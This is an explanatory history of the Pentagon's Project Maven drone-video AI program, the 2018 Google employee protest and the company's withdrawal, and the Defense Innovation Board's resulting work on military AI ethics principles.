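# Project Maven, the Google protests and the Pentagon's 2018 request for AI ethics principles

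## What Project Maven did and how Google came to work on it, 2017 to early 2018

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense (DoD) program that applies machine learning to military intelligence. DoD began it in April 2017, at first to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, and Google joined as a subcontractor that September. Google's employees learned of the work in early 2018, thousands of them signed a petition against it, and the company let its contract lapse. In July 2018 DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of outside technologists and executives, to propose ethics principles for military AI, and DoD adopted five principles in February 2020. Whether those principles addressed the employees' objections depends partly on what Google had been building, and Google's public description of that work left out a good deal.

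### More video than analysts could watch

A single drone of the types the US flew against the Islamic State (ISIS) produced many terabytes of data a day. The defense analyst Gregory Allen (2017) reported that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of that. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where they had come from. But most of their work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the counts into a spreadsheet, and most of the recordings went unwatched. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force told a conference in 2017 that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

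Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo founding Project Maven on 26 April 2017. *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017) created a team whose first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of video from small tactical drones and medium-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against ISIS. The team had to organize the labeling of data, buy or write algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Work wanted tools for object detection, classification and alerts first, then similar tools for other areas of defense intelligence. He placed the team under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and told it to report to him every month. The memo does not mention weapons or strikes.

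Shanahan directed the project and Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it from day to day. They started with six people, none of them an expert in AI, and Allen put the cost at about $70 million. According to Allen, outside experts had advised DoD to begin with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. The project chose drone video because counting cars in it seemed to fit that advice.

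Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed Cukor at length for a history of the project, gives a different account in the book excerpt *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. She writes that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, and that surveillance was only part of the plan. Cukor's public remarks in the summer of 2017 are compatible with this account. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* quotes him as saying that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In the same talk, he said people and computers together would make weapon systems better at detecting objects. A program can help find targets without choosing them, and much of the later dispute over Maven was about how much that difference matters.

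### From labeled images to a possible strike

Maven's main software was an object detector, a program that draws a box around each thing it recognizes in an image and labels it, for example as "vehicle" or "person". A neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable weights) learns to do this from labeled examples rather than handwritten rules, so the work began with people labeling images. By December 2017 they had labeled more than 150,000, Allen reported, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, or at another resolution. Cukor's immediate list had 38 classes of object.

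During training, the network predicts boxes and labels for an image. A program measures how far the prediction is from the human annotation, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. DoD's ordinary computers were nearly useless for these calculations, so Maven had to build its own clusters of graphics processors.

The trained detector then runs on new video. The early software analyzed each frame separately, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. A box would appear when the detector recognized an object and vanish a moment later when it did not. Maven also tracked objects from frame to frame, and the team paired it with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps application that turns a position on the screen into map coordinates. Analysts corrected the detector's mistakes, and the corrections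 helped improve the next version.

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a pickup truck stopped beside a road with two people next to it. The video goes to a computer on the ground, where the detector draws three boxes, labels them "vehicle", "person" and "person", and sends their positions to the map. The software does nothing further. An analyst checks the boxes, watches what the two people do, perhaps for hours, and compares this with other intelligence. Somebody then has to judge whether they are fighters or farmers with a flat tire. Allen pointed out that drone video can be used to establish whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities and so may be open to attack. A commander decides whether to strike, and if so, a crew fires.

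Software of this kind is called decision support because it informs a human choice, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself. The boxes still affect that choice. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and an analyst with that much more video to watch will tend to look where the boxes are and may overlook a child in a doorway whom the detector missed.

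### First use in the field

Maven's first algorithms reached a combat zone in early December 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) described how they analyzed video from ScanEagles, small surveillance drones, for special operations analysts at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. The software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and around 80 percent after little more than a week and six revisions. The team had trained it on archived video from elsewhere in the region, and Shanahan said the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals.

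Manson's account is much less flattering. She places the first use in Somalia, which the team chose partly because a failure there would upset few people. The flickering boxes distracted the operators, the software marked everything in sight, and they soon gave up on it. Kraus (2026) adds in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of her book, that they disconnected it altogether. A Maven contractor later persuaded them to try again, and during a live raid the algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

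These may be two deployments or two accounts of the same one. The percentages may also measure different things, since a detector can label most real objects correctly and still draw many boxes where there is no object. Shanahan was speaking for a program that had promised results by the end of the year. Manson's account draws on hundreds of interviews, including some with Maven supporters who admitted how badly it had begun, and is probably the better guide to those first months.

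### What Google supplied

Cukor wanted Google above all other companies. According to Manson, he first approached DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, but got no reply. He also failed to recruit Google Brain, a research group within Google. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers, agreed. It won the work in September 2017, The Intercept (2018) reported, for an 18-month term ending in March 2019.

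Google already had a connection to the Pentagon through Eric Schmidt, who was Alphabet's executive chairman until early 2018 and also chaired the Defense Innovation Board. The board's members had an "advisory role" on Maven, according to minutes cited in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that made the contract public in March 2018. This does not show that Schmidt arranged the contract.

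A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing open-source TensorFlow APIs to help recognize objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free toolkit for building neural networks, and an API is the interface through which other programs use it. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Anyone could download TensorFlow, so it was unclear from this statement what DoD was paying for.

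The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes an internal timeline in which Google's engineers work on detection, classification and limited tracking, refine the user interface with the military, and consider "more challenging use-cases". In October 2017 Shanahan met 50 members of the team at Google. A week later some of them visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would start testing the product in June 2018. Those dates suggest that other suppliers built most of what the military fielded in December 2017, though DoD declined to name its contractors.

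Google was also meant to build the interface that would display all this. Quartz, summarizing emails that Gizmodo had obtained, described a pitch for a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles and crowds across a whole city. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes Cukor's further idea of a white dot on a digital map that an operator could click to take a coordinate and target it. Google's phrase "non-offensive" was accurate in the sense that its software would neither fly a drone nor fire a missile, but it poorly describes what the customer wanted the coordinates for.

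### The contract, the money and the emails

Google worked through ECS Federal, a technology contractor in Virginia, and had no direct contract with DoD. The researcher Jack Poulson told Marketplace that Google does not appear in the federal procurement records for the deal. Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, explained the advantage to colleagues in September 2017: the terms barred press releases without mutual consent, and DoD would say nothing about Google unless Google approved.

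Black herself warned that the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, had been excited at the prospect of winning Maven, according to emails quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018), but she worried about the publicity. She called the subject "red meat to the media" and feared a story about Google secretly building AI weapons, which would damage the image of "Humanistic AI" that she and Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had been promoting. Google announced nothing until the press found out.

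The same emails contain most of the figures that later caused confusion about the size of the deal.

| Amount | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Greene, to staff in 2018 | The value of the contract as Google described it to employees |
| $15 million | Black, in September 2017 | Google's share over 18 months |
| $25–30 million | Black, in the same email | The total deal, including other companies' shares |
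| $250 million a year | Black, in the same email | Expected annual spending once the program had grown |

Google never publicly explained the difference between the $9 million and $15 million figures, and its spokesperson declined to discuss the emails. The Intercept took the largest figure, $250 million a year, as revenue that Google expected for itself, but Black wrote that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", which fits DoD's total spending on Maven at least as well. In that case, Google would have received only part of it. The whole program had cost about $70 million by the end of 2017, and DoD added another $100 million in the month after the contract became public, so a budget of that size was plausible.

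Google's sales staff hoped Maven would lead to a much larger contract. Black told colleagues that Maven was "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about moving DoD to the cloud. The memo did not leak, but The Intercept concluded that it concerned the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years that DoD had announced the day before. Amazon and Microsoft already sold cloud services that could hold secret data, and Google did not. Black reported that the Pentagon was now "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she called priceless. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) also describes executives who saw Maven as a way into military and intelligence work. This evidence suggests that the $9 million figure, even if correct, understates what Google stood to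 gain.

### What the rules covered

The main public rule on military AI at the time covered weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not promise that a human will always make the decision or hold a veto, though some readers thought it did. ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, a critique from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called the policy widely misperceived. The directive allows one class of autonomous weapon, which an operator can supervise and stop, to defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks as long as it does not select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons for most other uses of force need the approval of three senior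 officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review in an urgent military need.

Maven was a borderline case under the directive. The directive exempts unarmed drones such as the ScanEagle, and Work had set Maven up as an intelligence program. But Maven was due to process video next from the larger Reaper drones, which carry missiles. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system also includes "cueing potential targets to human operators", which comes close to describing an object detector. One could argue that Maven became part of a weapon system once its detections were used in strikes. Even so, semi-autonomous weapons need no special approval from senior officials as long as a human selects the target, as was the case with Maven.

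The wider reading would have affected testing. The directive requires rigorous checks of weapon software before use, and new checks after later changes to show that they have not broken a safety feature. Maven's team revised its algorithm six times in about eight days during a live operation, and Cukor held that the only way to improve AI was to put it on the battlefield before it was reliable. For software that only advised an analyst, the directive did not limit how often the boxes could be wrong or specify what the analyst had to check before reporting a marked object up the chain of command.

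## The protest inside Google and the company's withdrawal, March 2018 to March 2019

Some Google employees objected to Maven soon after the company won the work in September 2017. An organizer using the pseudonym Kim later described the protest to the writer Ben Tarnoff. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about the project, and a group from Google Cloud, Google Brain, DeepMind and other parts of the company had taken its concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. Kim said human resources and ethics staff dismissed the complaints. Around the end of February the group described Maven on Google's internal social network, which is how most of the company first heard of it.

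BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Google engineers known as the "Group of Nine" had already refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates computers from other networks. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature. Current and former employees called this boycott a catalyst for the larger protest.

### From the press reports to Greene's announcement

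Conger and Cameron made the contract public on 6 March 2018, and The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) followed the same day. Google employees circulated an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. About 100 people signed it on the first night and 1,000 within a day, Kim said. At a company-wide meeting that month, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had apart from the question period. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being allowed to ask the question was their voice. Another 500 or 600 people signed the letter that day.

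The letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers, when the New York Times reported on it on 4 April (Shane and Wakabayashi, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, 2018). It had over 4,000 by mid-May and eventually nearly 5,000 (Kowitt, *Inside Google's Civil War*, 2019), or roughly 7 percent of Google's approximately 70,000 employees.

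Executives responded by holding three two-hour sessions on Maven, for the American, European and Asian offices, which anyone in the company could join. At a town hall in April, Greene called Maven a "proof of concept". She said Google was drafting ethical principles and would not commit to more work of this kind until it had them, and she reportedly regretted that it had signed the Maven contract without any. She repeated that Google would not build weapons but did not define "weapons". Executives had presented Maven to employees as a small, one-off project, but Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018), which described the town hall, also quoted a senior defense official who called Maven a "pathfinder" for further collaboration. Kim thought the loss of trust hurt executives as much as anything the organizers did.

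On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Their reasons ranged from a lack of transparency to ethical objections, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that she felt betrayed and that Google was building "several steps toward killer drones". Tarnoff and some news reports say dozens resigned, but the safer figure is "at least a dozen", from Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), published in early June.

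Academics published a letter of support on the day of the Gizmodo report. It had more than 90 signers at first, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 by 25 June. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google's co-founder Larry Page at Stanford. Kim believed their support gave the employees credibility and put pressure on Fei-Fei Li, who was also a Stanford professor.

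Greene told her staff on 1 June that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Kim had seen colleagues losing heart by then, and the announcement came as a surprise. Google published its AI Principles six days later.

### What the employees argued

Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the employees' letter in full. In it, they demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

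Greene had already assured employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers did not dispute this, but answered that her assurance ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications" and that the military could easily use the software to assist with those tasks once Google had delivered it. They added, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." On this view, a supplier who can foresee how a customer will use a product shares responsibility for that use, even when the customer makes the final decision.

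The letter does not say how far that responsibility extends. Weapon makers can download TensorFlow too, and few of the signers would have held Google responsible for that. They called Maven a "customized AI surveillance engine" for the military, which suggests they saw it as different because Google knew the customer and was fitting the product to its needs. They objected to military surveillance itself as well as to "potentially lethal outcomes", so proof that Maven would never contribute to a death would have answered only part of their complaint.

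Their other reasons concerned Google's own interests. They wrote that the contract would damage the brand, make it harder to hire talented people, betray users' trust, and place Google alongside Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They considered it no less risky even though Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, because Google's motto, "don't be evil", and its reach into the lives of billions of people set it apart. The warning about hiring had some support. One of the employees who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, as repeated in Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018).

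### How well Google's defense held up

Google answered that the work was non-offensive, that it used open-source software, and that humans would review whatever the software flagged. In an April statement, the company added that the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious work. General Steve Wilson, vice chief of staff of the Air Force, supported the company that month and said Maven was not "using machines in a targeting function".

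The claim about human review was accurate, and in its first months the software was too unreliable for anyone to do without the analyst.

Google's account of the software was misleading. In April it told the New York Times that it had supplied only open-source object recognition software available to any cloud customer. But TensorFlow does not come with a detector trained on drone video, and according to the leaked timeline, Google's engineers were working on one. The academics also pointed out in ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* that Google was supplying engineering expertise along with the code. Google later treated this difference as morally relevant in its own principles, which list whether Google is providing general-purpose tools or "developing custom solutions" among the factors for judging a project.

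The Intercept cast doubt on the "non-offensive" description in March, reporting that analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes on ISIS, though it did not describe a particular strike. *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) described the work as "low-res object identification" meant to save lives, and acknowledged that Google could not control every downstream use of its technology. Greene thus came close to conceding the point of the employees, who had argued that this lack of control was a reason not to build it.

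The employees wrote that Maven used "wide area motion imagery", which covers a large area such as a whole town at once. The first version in the field instead used video from ScanEagles, which covers a much smaller area. But the employees' description fits the citywide tool that Google was pitching, and the academics noted that DoD planned to extend Maven to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that can cover entire towns.

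The academics also wrote that commanders would be tempted to weaken or drop human review as they came to trust the detector. DoD already planned to put image analysis on board armed drones, they wrote, and from there it would be "a short step" to drones that kill without supervision. This prediction about later systems does not show that Google had misdescribed the one it was working on. The step is also longer than the academics suggest, because a weapon that attacks by itself must decide whether a person is a lawful target, and Maven's detector only found people.

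Their objection to signature strikes applies more directly to Maven as it existed. In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the target is and infer from a pattern of behavior that the person is a fighter. The academics cited the practice of counting adult men as militants and argued that more accurate image analysis would not solve the problem. Even if a detector correctly labels a man "person" every time and tracks him from house to house, analysts still have to infer from his movements whether he is a fighter, and better tracking gives them more movements to base that inference on. Human review does not protect against a wrong inference if the reviewer is the person who makes it.

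The academics also feared that Google might combine its users' personal data with military surveillance. They presented this as a possibility and offered no evidence that Google had done it.

### The case for staying

Robert Work, who had founded Maven and left DoD in July 2017, attacked the withdrawal at a conference in Washington on 26 June 2018. He said DoD had picked Maven because it seemed "the absolute least objectionable thing" it could ask for (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Former Top Defense Official*). Gorgon Stare alone occupied 21 analysts, who got through about 15 percent of its video. Work accepted that the analysis might lead to a strike. But he said it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians, and could prevent errant strikes by US forces (Breaking Defense, *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?*, 2018). He called the employees' reasoning "a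 bank shot" because humans would review the data before any strike (C4ISRNET, 2018).

Work also accused the employees of creating a "moral hazard", the economic term for a situation in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the losses. He seems to have meant that the employees could avoid complicity in war while soldiers and civilians suffered the consequences of their refusal.

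Maven could save civilians. If the software shows an analyst that there is a child in the courtyard, the analyst can warn the commander. But the same software can find a person whom the commander then decides to kill, and faster analysis may lead to more strikes as well as more careful ones. Work's figure of 500 was hypothetical. Knowing whether Maven saved lives overall would require comparing the wrongful deaths it prevented with those it contributed to, and neither Work nor Google offered that comparison. Scientific American's *How Google Could Help End War*, an opinion piece in favor of renouncing military contracts, cites an estimate by the monitoring group Airwars that the US-led coalition against ISIS had killed at least 6,259 civilians since 2014. That figure could be a reason to improve the analysis or a reason not to help the people who order the strikes.

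Two speakers at the same conference doubted Work's use of lives saved as a measure. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, said that this count obscured a technology's indirect effects, and that a multinational company's work for the US military might also help other countries. Christina Monaco, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US government, asked how anyone could count the lives saved by avoiding an action. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports both replies.

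Work's other argument concerned China. Google had opened an AI center in Beijing, and he said that under China's policy of "civil-military fusion", the Chinese military would use anything developed there. He did not name any project at the center that had helped the military. If he was right, Google's employees had been inconsistent, but they could have fixed that by opposing the Beijing center as well. Google's refusal to work with DoD would help rivals only if its departure set the US military back. Work feared that other companies would follow Google. Breaking Defense quoted an estimate that only two of the top 100 AI companies did business with DoD, which left few firms to replace Google, but it judged that bureaucracy and low profits kept technology firms away far more than ethics did.

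Josh Marcuse, the executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, said that AI was "really, really dangerous" and that the Pentagon wanted companies to help it use the technology safely. This is a serious argument for cooperation to engineers who care how the military uses their work, since DoD will build such systems anyway and people who leave cannot fix them. But it assumes that a supplier's engineers have some say over how the customer uses the product, and Google's engineers had no obvious say in which objects DoD looked for or what happened to the people it found.

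Work also complained that, as he understood it, the employees had never talked to DoD. Most of them had little chance to do so before Google signed the contract, because the company had kept it quiet.

Kim answered some of these arguments in the interview with Tarnoff. Kim said appeals to American national security had little effect inside Google because many of the protest's supporters came from parts of the world where the US military had been very destructive. That explains why the appeals failed to persuade, but it does not show that they were wrong. Another argument was that someone else would build Maven if Google did not. Kim replied that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse. There was some sign of this in 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) mentions a letter from Amazon employees against selling facial recognition to governments,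 and Microsoft employees also objected to building technology for warfare.

### What Google conceded

Greene wrote on 7 June that Google Cloud "honors its contracts," so work on Maven could continue for another nine months. Kim wanted the company to stop at once and admit that it had made a mistake. Some reports said incorrectly that Google had canceled the project.

Most accounts give March 2019 as the end of the contract, and Bloomberg quotes Greene giving that date. *Reports* (2018), a news story published at the time of her announcement, gives the end of 2019 instead. This is almost certainly an error, because the story also describes the deal as an 18-month contract, and 18 months from September 2017 is March 2019.

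Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's report that Greene told staff Google would not choose Maven again because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Pichai played down the backlash's influence later that year. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, adding that he had listened to people who actually worked on AI. Those people were among the protesters, so the two explanations are compatible. But Greene's account is more convincing because she was speaking to her own staff as she announced the decision.

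The employees also got a published policy, though a narrower one than they had asked for. In its AI Principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

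These clauses may not have prohibited Maven. Google could have argued that the detector's principal purpose was to sort video, and that it facilitated injury only indirectly because an analyst and a commander were involved between a detection and a missile strike. A critic could have replied that finding people for a commander to strike is a very direct form of help. The surveillance clause depends on "internationally accepted norms", which Google did not identify, and would presumably allow much lawful military surveillance. The clause on overall harm also let Google proceed with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and Work argued that Maven's did.

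The principles explicitly allowed other work with the military, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene added productivity tools and cloud services to the list. The employees had asked for a ban on Google or its contractors building any "warfare technology". Google's promise covered only AI and did not mention contractors.

They had also asked for enforcement. Google set up internal reviews, but the principles gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce them. Castelino doubted that the principles could stop Google from taking on another project like Maven, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, welcomed the weapons pledge. A later version of Google's *AI Principles* said that the list of excluded applications "may evolve", and Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

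The principles had some influence in the meantime. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the JEDI cloud contract, saying it was not sure the work would fit the principles. Fortune (2018) reported that Google also disliked DoD's plan to give the whole contract to one company. Since Google had a commercial reason to leave too, the decision is weak evidence of how much the principles would restrain it when it could win a contract.

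### The successor contractor

As the Maven contract neared its end in 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told employees in an email obtained by The Intercept that another technology company would take over the work. Walker did not name the company but said it would use Google's ordinary cloud platform "to support some workloads". He said the contractor would get a basic computing service, not Google's AI services, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

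Renting out processors is a much smaller contribution than building a detector, and the principles' distinction between general-purpose tools and custom solutions supports Walker's decision. But Maven had been short of computing power, and Walker did not say whether the contractor would train detectors on Google's computers or use them for something more routine. He also did not explain how Google would be paid. The employees had written that Google could not pass its moral responsibility to third parties, and under this arrangement a third party would do the Maven work partly on Google's machines.

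## The Pentagon's request to the Defense Innovation Board and its result, July 2018 to February 2020

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. Less than five weeks later, DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to develop AI principles for the department.

### The board and its chairman

The board began work in April 2016 as a group of private-sector leaders advising the secretary of defense, according to Ferdinando's (2018) *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*. Its members in 2019 included the roboticist Daniela Rus, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Milo Medin, whom the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* identifies as a Google vice president. The board can only recommend policies, which DoD is free to ignore.

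Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, asked Eric Schmidt to lead the Defense Innovation Board when they met at Davos in 2016, according to *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’*, a New York Times profile archived by News Sniffer. That year Schmidt told a four-star general, "You absolutely suck at machine learning," according to Tech Brew's *Eric Schmidt Is De Facto Liaison Between Defense and Tech* (2020). In July 2018 Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet's board.

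Some people inside the Pentagon thought this arrangement improper. Roma Laster, a DoD official on the board's staff, challenged the department's close relationship with Schmidt and lost her place on the staff in November 2017. Her story comes from *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a ProPublica investigation that Mother Jones also carried. GeekWire's summary of the investigation adds that Google won a $17 million subcontract for image recognition after a trip on which Schmidt had remarked on the military's outdated technology. If this is the same deal, $17 million is a third figure for Google's share of Maven. The order of events does not prove that Schmidt's remark led to the contract.

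Concern about board members' conflicts of interest continued into 2022, when Warren (2022), a Democratic senator, wrote to the secretary of defense that advisory boards without strong oversight can give their members an unfair advantage in winning contracts and influencing policy. According to her press release, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), members are legally barred from taking part personally and substantially in matters that affect their own finances, and the secretary must ensure that they comply.

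The ethics principles did not involve awarding a contract, so any conflict of interest over them was less direct. Still, Alphabet stood to gain if the principles made military work more acceptable to engineers. Schmidt assigned the project to a subcommittee and chaired the final vote, in which Medin took part. The minutes contain no sign that either man favored Google, but they are brief.

### The request

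Brendan McCord announced the request at the board's public meeting in Mountain View, California, on 11 July 2018. He was head of machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies. C4ISRNET reported that DoD wanted the board to help develop "AI principles for defense" by later that year, together with "multiple stakeholders". McCord said the department's work would cover ethics, humanitarian considerations, and short- and long-term AI safety. In his reported remarks, he did not ask for a review of Maven or a list of forbidden uses. The announcement was a small part of a talk about the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which would coordinate AI work across DoD. Ferdinando's official news story about the meeting did not mention the announcement.

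Accounts differ on who made the request. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, names Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) attributes it only to "DOD leadership". Josh Marcuse, the board's executive director, said the demand came from inside the department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and that Mattis gave it his "full and enthusiastic" support. These accounts are compatible because the board advises the secretary, while the JAIC, whose plans McCord was presenting, came under Deasy's office.

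### How far the protest caused it

McCord spoke less than six weeks after Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract, and the timing suggests a connection. C4ISRNET described the Pentagon as following Google and IBM, which had published AI principles to reassure their employees and the public.

In January 2019 Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* described the effort as "in part" a response to Maven. The article does not attribute that judgment to an official, but in it Marcuse came close to saying the same. He said that showing DoD to be cautious and rigorous in its testing would address many of the concerns that "partners and potential partners have raised". Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, said that some scientists worried about where projects like Maven might lead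 and that public principles would clarify DoD's intentions.

Klare writes that DoD's leaders began the study because they feared more resistance of the kind they had met at Google. He also describes the study as a response of sorts to the campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons. He took part in the board's closed consultations as a fellow of the Arms Control Association, but cites no official for this account of the leaders' motives.

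DoD also had its own reasons for the request. In June 2018 it created the JAIC and sent Congress an AI strategy that, according to a spokesperson, emphasized a commitment "to lead in military ethics and AI safety". A center meant to spread AI throughout the department would have needed some policy on its use even if nobody at Google had objected. But DoD delivered the strategy just after three months of public argument over Maven, so the protest may have contributed to its interest in ethics.

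Section 238 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is a less likely cause of the request. It required the official in charge of DoD's AI work to help develop ethical and legal policies, and the board's supporting document describes the board's work as "in support of this NDAA mandate". But President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018, a month after McCord's announcement, so it could not have obliged officials to make the request when they did. Congress was already working on the bill in July, and officials may have seen the requirement coming.

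The board's papers never discuss the protest. Its proposal, *AI Principles* (2019), mentions neither Maven nor Google. The supporting document mentions Maven once, as an example of object classification in an appendix on testing, and Google only in passing. It lists trust and closer work with industry among the reasons for having principles, but it says that DoD's ties with companies and universities had faltered over thirty years, which would mean the trouble began long before Maven. The board's chair, Eric Schmidt, was Google's former chief executive, so the board had an obvious reason to stay out of the dispute, and its silence is weak evidence of whether the protest influenced its work.

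Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven and now directed the JAIC, was more open about it in February 2020. According to PBS, he said the principles were helping DoD regain support from the technology industry. "There was a thirst for having this discussion," he said, though he also thought the angst was sometimes "a little hyped". He was describing the principles' effect, not DoD's reason for requesting them, but his remark fits what Marcuse had said a year earlier.

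The protest was probably one of several causes of the request. DoD would have needed an AI policy once it had set up the JAIC, but it could have written one internally. It instead chose to ask a board of technologists, hold hearings at universities and publish the result, most likely to win over the kind of people who had objected to Maven.

### The case for public principles

The argument for publishing principles started from a gap in DoD policy. Directive 3000.09 covered autonomy in weapons, but Scharre pointed out that DoD had no broader policy on AI across its missions. An engineer working on Maven's detector could look up the rules for a missile that chooses its own target, but not for software that marks objects on an analyst's screen. Google's managers also had no such rules to show their employees, who had not been persuaded by the managers' own assurances. Defense One judged that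 DoD had been more consistent about Maven than Google had. Officials hoped a published list would let companies take military work without giving mixed messages to their staff and the public.

The principles were also meant for service members. Marcuse said the Army or the Marine Corps could use them to write training manuals, and the board built scenarios from questions commanders had raised. The board argued that the time to discuss norms was now, "long before there has been an incident".

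Some doubted that AI needed separate principles. In *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, Niewood (2019) argued that AI did not fundamentally change how the military uses advanced weapons. For example, torpedoes already search for their targets, and many air-to-air missiles lock on only after launch. The board agreed that existing law applies to AI and that people remain responsible for it. But it replied that machine learning depends on huge data sets, is hard to test, and makes mistakes no human would, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. These problems were much closer to Maven's than to those of torpedoes.

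The argument is weakest in assuming that publishing the principles would earn trust. A worried engineer needs to know what the principles permit and whether DoD obeys them. Defense One reported that DoD's leaders would decide privately how to put them into practice, and that Marcuse thought it important that they could do so. The engineer would then have to rely on assurances that outsiders could not check, much as Google's employees had in 2018.

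### Fifteen months of consultation

McCord had wanted the principles before the end of 2018. In January 2019 the board announced a "yearlong" effort, according to Inside Defense, while Defense One reported a June target. In July the subcommittee was still presenting its work, according to DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board Holds Quarterly Public Meeting* (2019).

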